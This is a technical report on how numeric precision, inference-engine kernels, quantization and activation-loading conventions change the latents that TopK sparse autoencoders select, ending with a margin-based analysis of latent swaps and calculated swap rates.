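# Applying TopK sparse autoencoders to activations from other inference engines and numeric precisions

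## Sparse autoencoders, TopK selection and the implementations of a model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a long, learned list called a dictionary. Researchers use these vectors to interpret the model. For example, if one vector appears mostly on text inside quotation marks, its presence on a new token is a hint that the model represents quotation there. A dictionary is trained once, on internal states produced by one program, but other people download it and apply it to the same model running on different software and often different hardware. The two programs produce values that agree closely but not exactly, and one popular family of dictionaries includes a step that can turn a difference in the third digit into a different selection of vectors.

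### What the dictionary reads and writes

A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block mixes in information from other tokens and an MLP block processes each token alone. Both blocks add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A residual-stream activation is its value for one token at one depth, which consists of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and several thousand in larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

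The bet behind sparse autoencoders is that such a vector is approximately a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from many more directions than the vector has coordinates. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

a = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc

z = σ(a)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row per dictionary entry, so the vector a holds one score per entry (papers call this a "pre-activation"). The function σ sets most of the scores to zero and keeps the rest, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ closer to x while z stays sparse.

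Each coordinate of z is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the concepts that researchers think the model uses. Here, "feature" means a latent that someone has given an interpretation. The latents with a non-zero value on a token form the active set, and L0 is the average size of that set. A common measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean.

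Some papers subtract a bias b from x before encoding, and others don't. Both forms can compute the same function, because the term −W_enc b is constant and can be folded into b_enc, as Lieberum and colleagues do after training.

### Selection by rank and by threshold

Early dictionaries for language models used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero, and a training penalty that pushed the values in z down. A ReLU is continuous, and changing a score changes its output by at most the same amount. But the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be large, and a ReLU lets through many small positive scores on tokens where the latent should be inactive.

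Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, had tried something blunter on images: keep the k highest activities in the hidden layer and discard the others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, brought this rule to language models, and TopK dictionaries descend from that work. In full:

1. Compute the scores a = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc.
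2. Keep the k largest and set all others to zero.
3. Apply a ReLU, in case one of the k is negative.
4. Decode.

Gao and colleagues leave b_enc out of their formula because they found that it makes no difference to the final error. They mention the ReLU in a footnote, since the k largest scores are almost always positive anyway. Their largest dictionary has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. A smaller one, for GPT-2 small, has 131,072 latents and k = 32, so TopK keeps one latent in 4,096 for each token. Before encoding an activation, they subtract the mean of its coordinates and rescale it to length 1, which is easy to forget when moving a dictionary between implementations.

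Step 2 is the one that matters for the rest of this report. Whether a latent is kept depends on its own score and on the scores of the other latents. The cutoff lies between the kth and (k+1)th largest scores, and a latent that crosses it either jumps from zero to its full value or drops from its full value to zero.

A JumpReLU dictionary has a jump too, in a different place. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold θ > 0, which training sets, and define

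JumpReLU_θ(a) = a · H(a − θ)

where H is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. A score above θ passes through unchanged and a score below θ becomes zero. No other latent enters into it, and the number of active latents varies from token to token.

BatchTopK is intermediate between these designs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) objected that TopK uses the same k latents on every token, however little the token contains. Their training step pools the scores from a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest. With their batch size of 4,096, k = 32 and 12,288 latents, it keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores. The average per token is still k, but in their measurements some tokens got a single latent and others more than 80.

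Ranking across a batch would be awkward at inference, because a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, θ, after training. They record the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each of a number of training-style batches, average these minima to get θ, and use JumpReLU with that θ for every latent. θ is estimated on the original activations and stays the same when the dictionary is applied to activations from another inference engine or numeric precision.

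Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without b_enc is a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by example so that exactly k latents are active. Under both rules, a latent is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a cutoff. That cutoff is constant under a threshold rule, whereas under TopK it depends on the other latents on the same token.

There is more than one way to select the k largest values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK baselines with an approximate routine from the JAX library, after finding that it gave similar results to exact selection and ran much faster.

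### Engines, kernels and number formats

A released language model consists of a file of weights and a description of how to combine them. The description specifies the mathematical operations, but not the order in which a program adds up several thousand products or how many digits it keeps in the intermediate results.

An inference engine is a program that runs a model for many users at once, grouping their requests into batches and managing memory. Well-known engines include vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) lists kernel design, scheduling and quantization among the techniques these systems combine. Researchers who train dictionaries often use simpler code that makes it easy to read activations from the middle of the network.

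A kernel is a function that runs on the graphics processor in many parallel threads. In an example from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, N threads add two vectors of length N, with each thread adding one pair of numbers. In practice, kernels do work such as multiplying matrices or computing attention, and several kernels can do the same job. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes vLLM as having multiple interchangeable attention backends, most of them wrappers around hand-optimized libraries. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) provides a mechanism that swaps kernels inside SGLang and vLLM without changing the engine's code, so the engine's name alone isn't enough to identify which arithmetic ran.

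A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much like scientific notation. The exponent bits determine the range, and the mantissa bits determine how finely the format divides it. The mantissa bit counts below include the implicit leading 1. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (Perez, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the range and mantissa figures for the floating-point rows, and the last column is calculated from them.

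| Format | Significant bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fp32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| fp8, E4M3 | 4 | 448 | 0.125 |
| fp8, E5M2 | 3 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| int4 | 16 evenly spaced levels | set by a scale factor | set by a scale factor |

bf16 is roughly fp32 with the last 16 bits rounded away. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, showed that networks train well in it, because it keeps the range of fp32, and *ZipCCL* (2026) calls it the most common format in language-model training, with Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral as examples. The price is precision. bf16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. The steps grow with the numbers, too: around 100 they are half a unit wide. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give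 Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012, which fp32 stores almost exactly and which both 16-bit formats round to 1.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two fp8 formats, and recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. The largest value E4M3 can represent is 448, so a program has to multiply the numbers by a scale factor before converting them, and divide it out later. Implementations don't always handle values above 448 the same way. *Golden Ruler* (2026) reports that, given the value 1000, one implementation of E4M3 returned 448 and another returned "not a number"; the standard permits both.

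Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in a format with fewer bits than the one used in training. For example, to convert a group of weights whose largest magnitude is 0.35 to int4, a program might divide each weight by a scale of 0.05, round the results to whole numbers between −7 and 7, and store those numbers along with the scale. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by the scale then gives 0.10. GPTQ and AWQ are more sophisticated quantization methods, and *Bench360* (2025) lists both among the formats that vLLM and LMDeploy, another inference engine, can load.

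A low-precision model usually mixes number formats. In the fp8 scheme of Perez and colleagues, the large matrix multiplications take fp8 inputs, while the running sums and other operations stay in higher precision. Converting a model to fp8 can have little effect on its outputs. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 16 bits to the fp8 format E4M3, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) went from 10.19 to 10.29. But perplexity measures the model's final predictions, so it doesn't show how much the conversion changed the activations in the middle of the network, which are the sparse autoencoder's input.

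The reference implementation is the code, precision and hardware that produced the activations used to train the dictionary. The target implementation is whatever produces the activations to which the dictionary is later applied. A frozen dictionary is one applied to the target's activations without retraining. Moving to another engine changes the arithmetic but not the model's weights, whereas quantizing the model changes both.

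### One token, six latents, k = 3

Suppose a TopK dictionary has six latents, and someone has looked at many examples and labelled latent 4 "years" and latent 6 "prices". The reference and target implementations process the same sentence, and their activations at the token "1999" differ slightly. In practice, this difference would change all six scores a little, but in this example it changes only the score of latent 6, from 1.50 to 1.53.

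| Latent | Score, reference | Value in the code | Score, target | Value in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 ("years") | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 6 ("prices") | 1.50 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The three largest scores belong to latents 1, 3 and 4 on the reference implementation, and to latents 1, 3 and 6 on the target. Latent 4 drops out even though its score is identical in both columns. This is a swap, in which one latent leaves the selected set and another enters it.

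The score changed by 0.03, or 2 percent, which is a little under four bf16 steps at that size. The code changed by much more, because one coordinate fell by 1.52 and another rose by 1.53, a distance of about 2.16. If the decoder directions of latents 4 and 6 have length 1 and are orthogonal, the reconstruction also moves by 2.16. If their cosine is 0.9 instead, the reconstruction moves by only 0.68, but the label in the report still changes from "years" to "prices".

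Adding 0.03 changed the active set because the third and fourth largest values were only 0.02 apart. Adding the same 0.03 to latent 1 would have left the set unchanged. With a plain ReLU in place of TopK, latents 4 and 6 would both have been active from the start, and the only change would have been one value rising from 1.50 to 1.53.

A model that always outputs its most probable next token is performing a selection with k = 1, and Yuan and colleagues found that this selection can change between runs. In one bf16 run, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, under a different hardware or batch configuration, "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. This is only an analogy for a TopK autoencoder, since a vocabulary is not a dictionary of latents and k is usually 32 or more. But the problem is similar, because the autoencoder's reported features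 differ even though the dictionary weights and the token are the same.

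## How activations differ between implementations

Two implementations of the same model can produce different inputs for a sparse autoencoder because they round differently, because one runs a quantized model, or because the activations come from different tensors with the same name. Rounding in the autoencoder's encoder is another source of differences. The effects of these causes vary by orders of magnitude, and more precise arithmetic removes only some of them.

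### Rounding and the order of sums

Floating-point addition is not associative. Because the program rounds after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Yuan and colleagues give a bf16 example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is more than halfway from 1 to the next bf16 number. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half that gap, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again for the same reason. In fp32 both orders give the same total.

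Each coordinate of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the order in which a GPU adds them can vary. A kernel splits the sum among threads and then combines the partial sums, and the split can depend on how many requests are in the batch. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs, so the number of GPUs affects which terms go into each partial sum. A different type of GPU may run a different kernel. The mathematical function is the same in all these cases.

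Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware, batch size and numeric precision affect a model's answers. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-tuned models on vLLM, always taking the most probable token. For each of bf16, fp16 and fp32, they used 12 configurations that combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 (nearly three problems), 5.74 in fp16 and zero in fp32. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the same model's answers differed at some point across configurations in bf16, against 2.2 percent in fp32. The instruction-tuned models varied less, with standard deviations below 2 points on AIME'24.

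These figures overstate how much the activations differ, because once one token differs, the two runs have different input. The probability of the top token before any divergence is a better guide, since the input is still the same in every configuration. This probability also varied most in bf16 and hardly at all in fp32. In the 7B reasoning model, it tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards. Yuan and colleagues offer only conjectures about the causes. For example, they suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate error.

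Kernels also differ in where they round. A textbook ("eager") implementation of attention computes a matrix of attention scores, rounds this matrix and its softmax to the working precision, then multiplies the softmax by the values. A fused kernel does all of this in one pass and can keep the intermediate results in higher precision. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the two by their logits, the model's raw scores for each candidate next token. In fp32, every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In bf16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the most probable token changed on 8.0 percent of prompts.

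*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) identifies three more places where fusing operations moves the rounding: the products that encode token positions, the outputs of the SiLU activation function, and the sums that update the residual stream. Many dictionaries take their input from the residual stream, so the last change affects that input directly.

### The gap between vLLM and Hugging Face

Dictionaries are often trained on activations from Hugging Face's Transformers library and then applied to a model served by vLLM. A user on vLLM's forum generated text with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in vLLM, then computed the log-probabilities of the same tokens with Transformers (*Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*). With both programs running in bf16, the relative difference in log-probabilities averaged 5.1 percent, with a median of 2.8 percent and a maximum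 of 38 percent. In fp32, the relative errors were below 1 percent.

Some of that gap arose after the last layer, where no dictionary is applied. When the user captured vLLM's logits and converted them to log-probabilities with PyTorch's function, the average gap fell to 4.1 percent and the median to 1.3 percent. For the token " not", vLLM reported a probability of 0.512, but converting its logits with PyTorch gave 0.548, the same as Transformers.

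The comparison covered only two prompts and one small model. Relative error also exaggerates the problem for tokens with probabilities near 1, because their log-probabilities are close to zero. The probabilities themselves differed by 0.006 on average. Nobody in the thread established the cause. The user suspected either the kernels or the way the tokens were processed, since vLLM had processed the generated tokens one at a time, while Transformers processed the finished text in one pass. Another participant blamed matrix multiplication.

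### From one layer into the residual stream

To see how a rounding error reaches the layer that a dictionary reads, let h_l be the residual stream before layer l, and let F_l(h_l) be what the layer adds to it. If the target implementation has h_l + δ_l instead, then after the layer the difference is

δ_{l+1} = δ_l + [F_l(h_l + δ_l) − F_l(h_l)] + ρ_l

The residual stream carries the old error δ_l forward. The bracketed term is the layer's response to that error and may partly cancel or amplify it. The last term, ρ_l, is the rounding difference this layer adds.

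Rounding to bf16 changes a coordinate by at most 0.39 percent. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the total error in a long vector is about 0.15 percent of its norm. A 48-layer model adds to the residual stream twice per layer, which gives 96 rounding errors. Together they would come to about 1.5 percent (0.15 × √96) if they were independent, or 14 percent if they all pointed the same way. This rough estimate ignores the bracket and any rounding inside the blocks.

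Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, ran the 48-layer Gemma-4-12B with the same weights in bf16 and fp32 and compared the activations. The median difference per token was between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of the vector's length, depending on the layer. That is close to the estimate for independent errors, but the estimate is crude, so the match could be luck. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a method for finding errors in distributed training, reports similar results for a GPT model in bf16. Relative errors stay within a small multiple of the format's precision, and longer sequences make little difference because attention shrinks the relative error. For comparison, Lee's 1.3 percent is 1.7 times the gap between 1 and the next larger bf16 number. But Lee also cites work in which rounding errors either died out or grew chaotically from layer to layer, so a small median doesn't rule out large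 errors on a few tokens.

Lee compared bf16 with fp32 but did not compare bf16 engines with each other. If two bf16 engines' deviations from fp32 were independent, the engines would differ from each other by √2 times as much as each differs from fp32, or up to about 1.8 percent. The difference could be far smaller if the engines share most of their kernels.

In the residual stream, these differences are only partly random noise. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* examined where exact values fall between the two nearest bf16 numbers. For the outputs of projections, attention and normalization, the exact values were spread almost evenly, with a concentration measure below 0.001 in all three models tested. For residual sums, the measure was 0.44 to 0.47. This is plausible because the sum of two bf16 numbers can fall at only a few points between neighbouring bf16 numbers. For example, 1.0078 +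 1.0156 is exactly halfway between two of them. The same rounding errors may therefore recur across tokens instead of averaging out.

Activations can differ even when the output text is identical. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in bf16 and fp16 on the same hardware, and between 49 and 100 percent of prompts gave different text. Error built up in the hidden states on every prompt, including those where the text matched. Repeated runs within one format were bit-identical under their deterministic settings, so averaging over repeated runs would not have reduced the error.

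### A quantized model is a different function

Exact arithmetic would remove the rounding differences above, but not the difference between a model and its quantized copy.

Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in bf16 but did all the arithmetic in fp32, which helps to separate the effect of weight precision from that of arithmetic precision. Fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged between configurations. Low-precision weights alone don't make outputs diverge between two machines, as long as both use the same weights.

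Quantizing a weight matrix W replaces it with W + ΔW, which changes the layer's output by ΔW x for an input x. Since ΔW is fixed, similar inputs get similar errors. Quantizing activations rounds x itself, and the error depends on the scale factor. An engine can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. This error enters a layer only through attention to those stored tokens.

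Whether converting weights between bf16 and fp32 changes their values depends on the direction. Loading bf16 weights in fp32 is exact, which is why Lee could use fp32 as a reference. Loading fp32 weights in bf16 rounds nearly all of them, so it is a mild form of quantization, though few people would call it that.

Quantizing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its outputs more than switching kernels does. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, rounding every linear-layer weight of a 28-layer model to the fp8 format E4M3 moved the logits by about one unit at most, while switching between eager and fused attention in bf16 moved them by about two. The comparison between these figures is loose.

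Error from fp8 quantization may arise earlier in the model than error from switching between bf16 and fp16. Du and colleagues compared bf16 with fp16 and recomputed only the final projection to the vocabulary in fp32, at steps where the top two logits were nearly tied. This raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, for the models where it worked best. When they quantized every linear layer to fp8, the same change gained only 1 point, because most of the disagreement came from the layers before the projection, which are the layers dictionaries take their inputs from. A later section covers how well features survive quantization.

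### The wrong tensor under the right name

The errors described so far come from imprecise computation. A user can also read the wrong quantity, and computing in fp32 does not fix that error.

In TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations, the default activations depend on the loader. The older loader, HookedTransformer, folds the normalization parameters into neighbouring weights and centres the weights that write to the residual stream. TransformerBridge, the recommended loader in version 3, keeps the activations as Hugging Face computes them, but has a compatibility mode that restores the old behaviour. The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a widely used library for sparse autoencoders, tells users of the older loader to turn the processing off because it "may break your SAE". The library's *Training SAEs* guide says it's often best to disable centring. The right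 choice for a given autoencoder is the processing it was trained with.

Centring, as the documentation of TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* describes it, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. The effect on an activation x is to subtract the mean of its coordinates, m, from every coordinate. In a model with LayerNorm this is harmless, since LayerNorm subtracts m anyway before the next block reads the stream. But a dictionary that reads the stream directly gets a different input, and the score of latent i changes by

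−m · S_i

where S_i is the sum of row i of the encoder matrix.

The displacement, as a fraction of the length of x, is |m| divided by the root mean square of the coordinates. If the mean is a tenth of the root mean square, the activation moves by 10 percent, nearly eight times the largest median difference that Lee measured between bf16 and fp32. As long as m keeps its sign, the error shifts a latent with a large positive S_i in the same direction on every token, so averaging over a million tokens doesn't remove it. Checking the output won't reveal the error either, because the model's predictions are unchanged.

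This problem doesn't affect the TopK dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, because their preprocessing subtracts the mean of the coordinates anyway. It also doesn't affect models with RMSNorm, such as Gemma 2, as long as the loader doesn't centre them. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would change what the model computes. The loading code that Lieberum and colleagues published for Gemma 2 switches centring off.

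Folding affects a different tensor. A normalization layer multiplies its normalized vector n by learned gains g, coordinate by coordinate, and the next matrix W then acts on the product. Folding absorbs the gains into the matrix:

W(g ⊙ n) = (W diag(g)) n

Folding the normalization gain g into the next weight matrix leaves the residual stream unchanged, but the vector between the normalization and the matrix becomes n instead of g ⊙ n. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP block from its input, on a model with folded gains. If the MLP input comes from an engine that doesn't fold them, each coordinate is off by a factor equal to its gain.

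The names for where activations are read cause similar trouble. In Gemma Scope, the attention dictionaries read the outputs of the attention heads before the final linear map, and the MLP-output dictionaries read after the normalization that follows the MLP. Another library could reasonably use "attention output" for the tensor after the linear map, or "MLP output" for the tensor before the normalization. Gemma Scope also counts layers from zero, so its layer 12 is the thirteenth block. According to the SAELens documentation, hook names differ between TransformerLens and Hugging Face. Its Hugging Face example takes the first element when a block returns several tensors. If an engine delays the residual addition to fuse it with the next normalization, that first element might be the block's output without the running sum.

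### Scale and the first token

Activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. During training, Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided each site's activations by a constant C, chosen so that the mean squared length became 1. Afterwards they rescaled the dictionary so that users could apply it to raw activations:

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

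Rescaling leaves the encoder matrix unchanged. The rescaled dictionary selects the same latents, but their values are C times as large, so a typical activation value recorded with one version does not apply to the other.

If the constant C wasn't folded into a dictionary, the user has to divide activations by C at inference. Skipping the division makes the activation C times too large but leaves the biases unchanged, which can change how the latents rank. Suppose the encoder matrix contributes 2.0 to latent A and 1.2 to latent B, and their biases are −0.5 and +0.4. With the division, B leads by 1.6 to 1.5. Without it, if C is 2, A leads by 3.5 to 2.8. A 1 percent change in the activation, about the size of the rounding differences that Lee found, would leave B ahead.

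Rescaling activations can change which latents a dictionary selects. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version and tried rescaling its activations to match the norm of the base model's. This reduced the number of active latents and made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse.

Activations at the first token of a sequence can be much larger than at other tokens. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured them at 13.72 times the ordinary norm in Gemma-2-2b and 54.84 times in Qwen2.5-3B. This study and Gemma Scope left such tokens out of training, so a user who includes them gives the dictionary inputs unlike any it was fitted to. If the target implementation omits the special start token that the reference inserted,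 the first ordinary word takes its place at the start of the sequence.

Including the first token can also distort the normalization constant, C. In a 1,024-token sequence from Qwen2.5-3B, the first token accounts for about 75 percent of the total squared length if the other tokens all have the same norm, so including it would make C almost twice as large. For Gemma-2-2b, C would grow by about 9 percent.

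### The dictionary's own arithmetic

Even if the activations are identical down to the last bit, the scores can differ, because each score is a sum over all the activation's coordinates and the order of that sum depends on the kernel. The scores also depend on the number format. bf16 is coarse enough for two scores to tie exactly (discussed in the next section), and a small bias can be lost to rounding. For example, 100 + 0.2 is 100 in bf16.

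In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) report that training dictionaries for Gemma 1 2B in bf16, with the biases kept in fp32, worked better than training everything in fp32. Their activations came from their own reimplementation of the model, which included quantized inference kernels. The reference implementation therefore isn't necessarily the most precise version of a model, or one that anyone else runs.

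Goodfire's study of dictionary precision is the most detailed. In it, chanind-goodfire trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents and k = 100 on 500 million tokens, using eleven combinations of number formats. Some combinations used low precision only for the weights or the matrix products. Others also used it for the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. The table gives the reconstruction error on the first tokens of sequences in Gemma-2-2b, relative to a dictionary trained entirely in fp32.

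| In low precision | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| Matrix products in fp8 (three variants) | 0.98–1.05 |
| Weights in bf16 | 0.99 |
| Weights and optimizer state in bf16 | 1.22 |
| bf16 weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| bf16 weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 |
| bf16 weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 |
| fp8 products, 8-bit integer state | 30.9 |
| bf16 weights, fp8 state | 65.7 |

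Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result equals the original value on average. Each of the first three rows is based on a single training run.

8-bit optimizer state does very little damage on ordinary tokens. Explained variance fell from 0.815 to 0.806, and the loss on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks was too small to distinguish from a change of random seed. All eleven recipes came within 24 percent of full precision on a class of unfamiliar tokens with smaller norms than usual, so unfamiliarity alone didn't cause the damage. Large norms did, but the damage didn't always increase with the norm. Qwen's first tokens have the larger relative norm, yet their error rose only 5.6-fold.

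In a separate test with learned thresholds, as in JumpReLU, 8-bit optimizer state left more latents active. Under the same settings, training ended with 17 active latents per token at full precision, 70 with 8-bit state, and 86 with 8-bit state and stochastic rounding. Rounding made the threshold updates so small that the thresholds barely rose. In a shorter run with one seed, keeping the thresholds' optimizer state in fp32 largely fixed the problem.

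None of this tests transfer, because each recipe produced a different dictionary and all the dictionaries for a given model used activations from the same bf16 copy of it. The worst failures come from optimizer state, which isn't used after training. The good results for bf16 weights are more relevant, but those dictionaries could adapt to the rounding during training, whereas an fp32 dictionary rounded after training cannot.

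Lieberum and colleagues trained all the Gemma Scope dictionaries in fp32, then tested them with both the dictionaries and the language model converted to bf16. At a given L0, splicing the reconstruction into the model raised its prediction loss by nearly the same amount in either format, and they concluded that the impact was negligible. But these dictionaries used JumpReLU rather than TopK, and the results were averaged over many tokens, so two runs could have the same average loss and L0 while selecting different latents on some of those tokens.

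## The margin at rank k and when two latents swap

The dictionary receives an activation x on the reference implementation and x + δ on the target, whatever the cause of the difference. Almost any δ changes almost every latent's score, but the selected set changes only if a latent outside the top k overtakes one inside it.

### The swap condition

Let w_i be row i of the encoder matrix. The score of latent i is w_i · (x − b) plus a constant, so on the target it changes by w_i · δ. Suppose that the reference implementation selects latent i and rejects latent j. On the target, j overtakes i when

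(w_j − w_i) · δ > a_i − a_j

The right side is the gap between the two scores on the reference. In the six-latent example, latent 6 was 0.02 behind latent 4 and gained 0.03 relative to it, so the two swapped. If δ had raised both scores by 0.03, the order would have stayed the same. Adding the difference between the two latents' rounding errors to the left side accounts for rounding inside the encoder.

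The selected set changes if and only if some rejected latent j overtakes some selected latent i. If no such pair changes order, the old k latents still outrank all the others. If j overtakes i, the old set is no longer the top k, because it contains i but not j. The latent that drops out need not be i. For example, if k = 32 and j passes the latent at rank 10, the previously selected latent that now has the lowest score drops out.

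*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes this condition geometrically. TopK selects a given set of latents when every latent in the set outscores every latent outside it. Each of these comparisons holds on one side of a hyperplane, so the activations that lead to the same set form a convex region. Together, the regions form a power diagram, which is like a Voronoi diagram (a division of space according to the nearest centre) except that each centre also has a weight. The reconstruction is a linear function of the activation plus a constant within each region, and it jumps at the boundaries between regions.

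Since the walls are flat, the distance from x to the wall between latents i and j is

(a_i − a_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The smallest of these distances, over all pairs of a selected and a rejected latent, is the shortest move of the activation that can change the selection. The latents at ranks k and k+1 always have the smallest score gap, but their wall isn't always the nearest. If their scores differ by 0.02 and their rows have length 1 and a cosine of 0.99, their wall is 0.14 away. Another pair with a gap of 0.05 and orthogonal rows of length 1 has a wall 0.035 away.

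Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary has about 4.2 million such pairs on each token. A cheaper test needs only the margin m and the length R of the longest encoder row. Two rows can differ by at most 2R, so no swap is possible if

‖δ‖ < m / 2R

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, proves a similar bound in terms of the scores while studying how changing one latent affects the latents selected at the next layer. The active set stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin and by less than the kth score. The first condition uses half the margin because the kth score can fall while the (k+1)th rises, and the second keeps the kth score positive.

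The norm test is safe but very pessimistic, because it is based on the worst possible direction for δ. A δ that points in a random direction in n dimensions changes the score of a unit-length row by only about ‖δ‖/√n. For example, suppose an activation with 4,096 coordinates and length 100 moves by 1, a relative change similar to what Lee found between bf16 and fp32. If R is 1, the norm test can rule out a swap only when the margin is above 2, but a random δ typically changes a score by about 1/64, or 0.016. Rounding errors in the residual stream aren't completely random, so some latents' scores may change by more than this.

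### Latents with nearly parallel rows

Two latents whose encoder rows are nearly parallel undergo almost the same change in score. For rows of length 1 with cosine c, the difference has length

‖w_j − w_i‖ = √(2 − 2c)

which is 1.41 for orthogonal rows, 0.45 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 for a cosine of 0.99. Most of what δ does to such a pair is to raise or lower both scores together, and that can't reorder them.

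Nearly parallel rows also produce nearly equal scores, which can offset this protection against swaps. If the two latents have the same bias, then a_i − a_j = (w_i − w_j) · (x − b), so the length of w_i − w_j appears on both sides of the swap condition and cancels. The condition then compares δ with x − b along the direction of w_i − w_j. Parallel rows do help when a difference in bias keeps the scores apart, because that difference doesn't shrink as the rows get closer.

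### A calculated swap rate

The swap condition determines whether two latents swap on a given token, but only if δ is known. Estimating how often they swap requires assumptions about the scores and their errors. The rates below are calculated from such assumptions, and nobody has checked them by running the same TopK dictionary on two engines.

Suppose that each score changes by an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the scores near the cutoff are scattered at random, with an average of ρ latents per unit of score. If ρ is 100, neighbouring scores are 0.01 apart on average.

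When ρσ is much less than 1, the errors are small compared with a typical gap, and only the latents at ranks k and k+1 have a realistic chance of trading places. Let D be the error of the lower one minus the error of the upper one, which has standard deviation √2 σ. They swap if D exceeds the margin. Under random scattering, the probability density of very small margins is about ρ, so

P(swap) ≈ ρ ∫₀^∞ P(D > g) dg = ρ E[max(D, 0)] = ρσ/√π

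When ρσ is much greater than 1, many latents lie within reach of the cutoff. The cutoff itself hardly moves, because about as many scores rise past it as fall below it. A selected latent at distance u above the cutoff leaves if its error ε is below −u. Summing over all distances gives the expected number of latents replaced on a token:

N ≈ ρ ∫₀^∞ P(ε < −u) du = ρσ/√(2π)

With ρ = 100 and σ = 0.001, ρσ is 0.1 and about 5.6 percent of tokens have a swap. If k is 32, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 active latents are swapped. With σ = 0.1, ρσ is 10 and TopK replaces about 4 latents on every token, which is an eighth of the active set if k is 32 and 3 percent if k is 128. Neither formula is accurate around ρσ = 1, but they give 0.56 and 0.40 there, so the choice between them matters little for a rough estimate.

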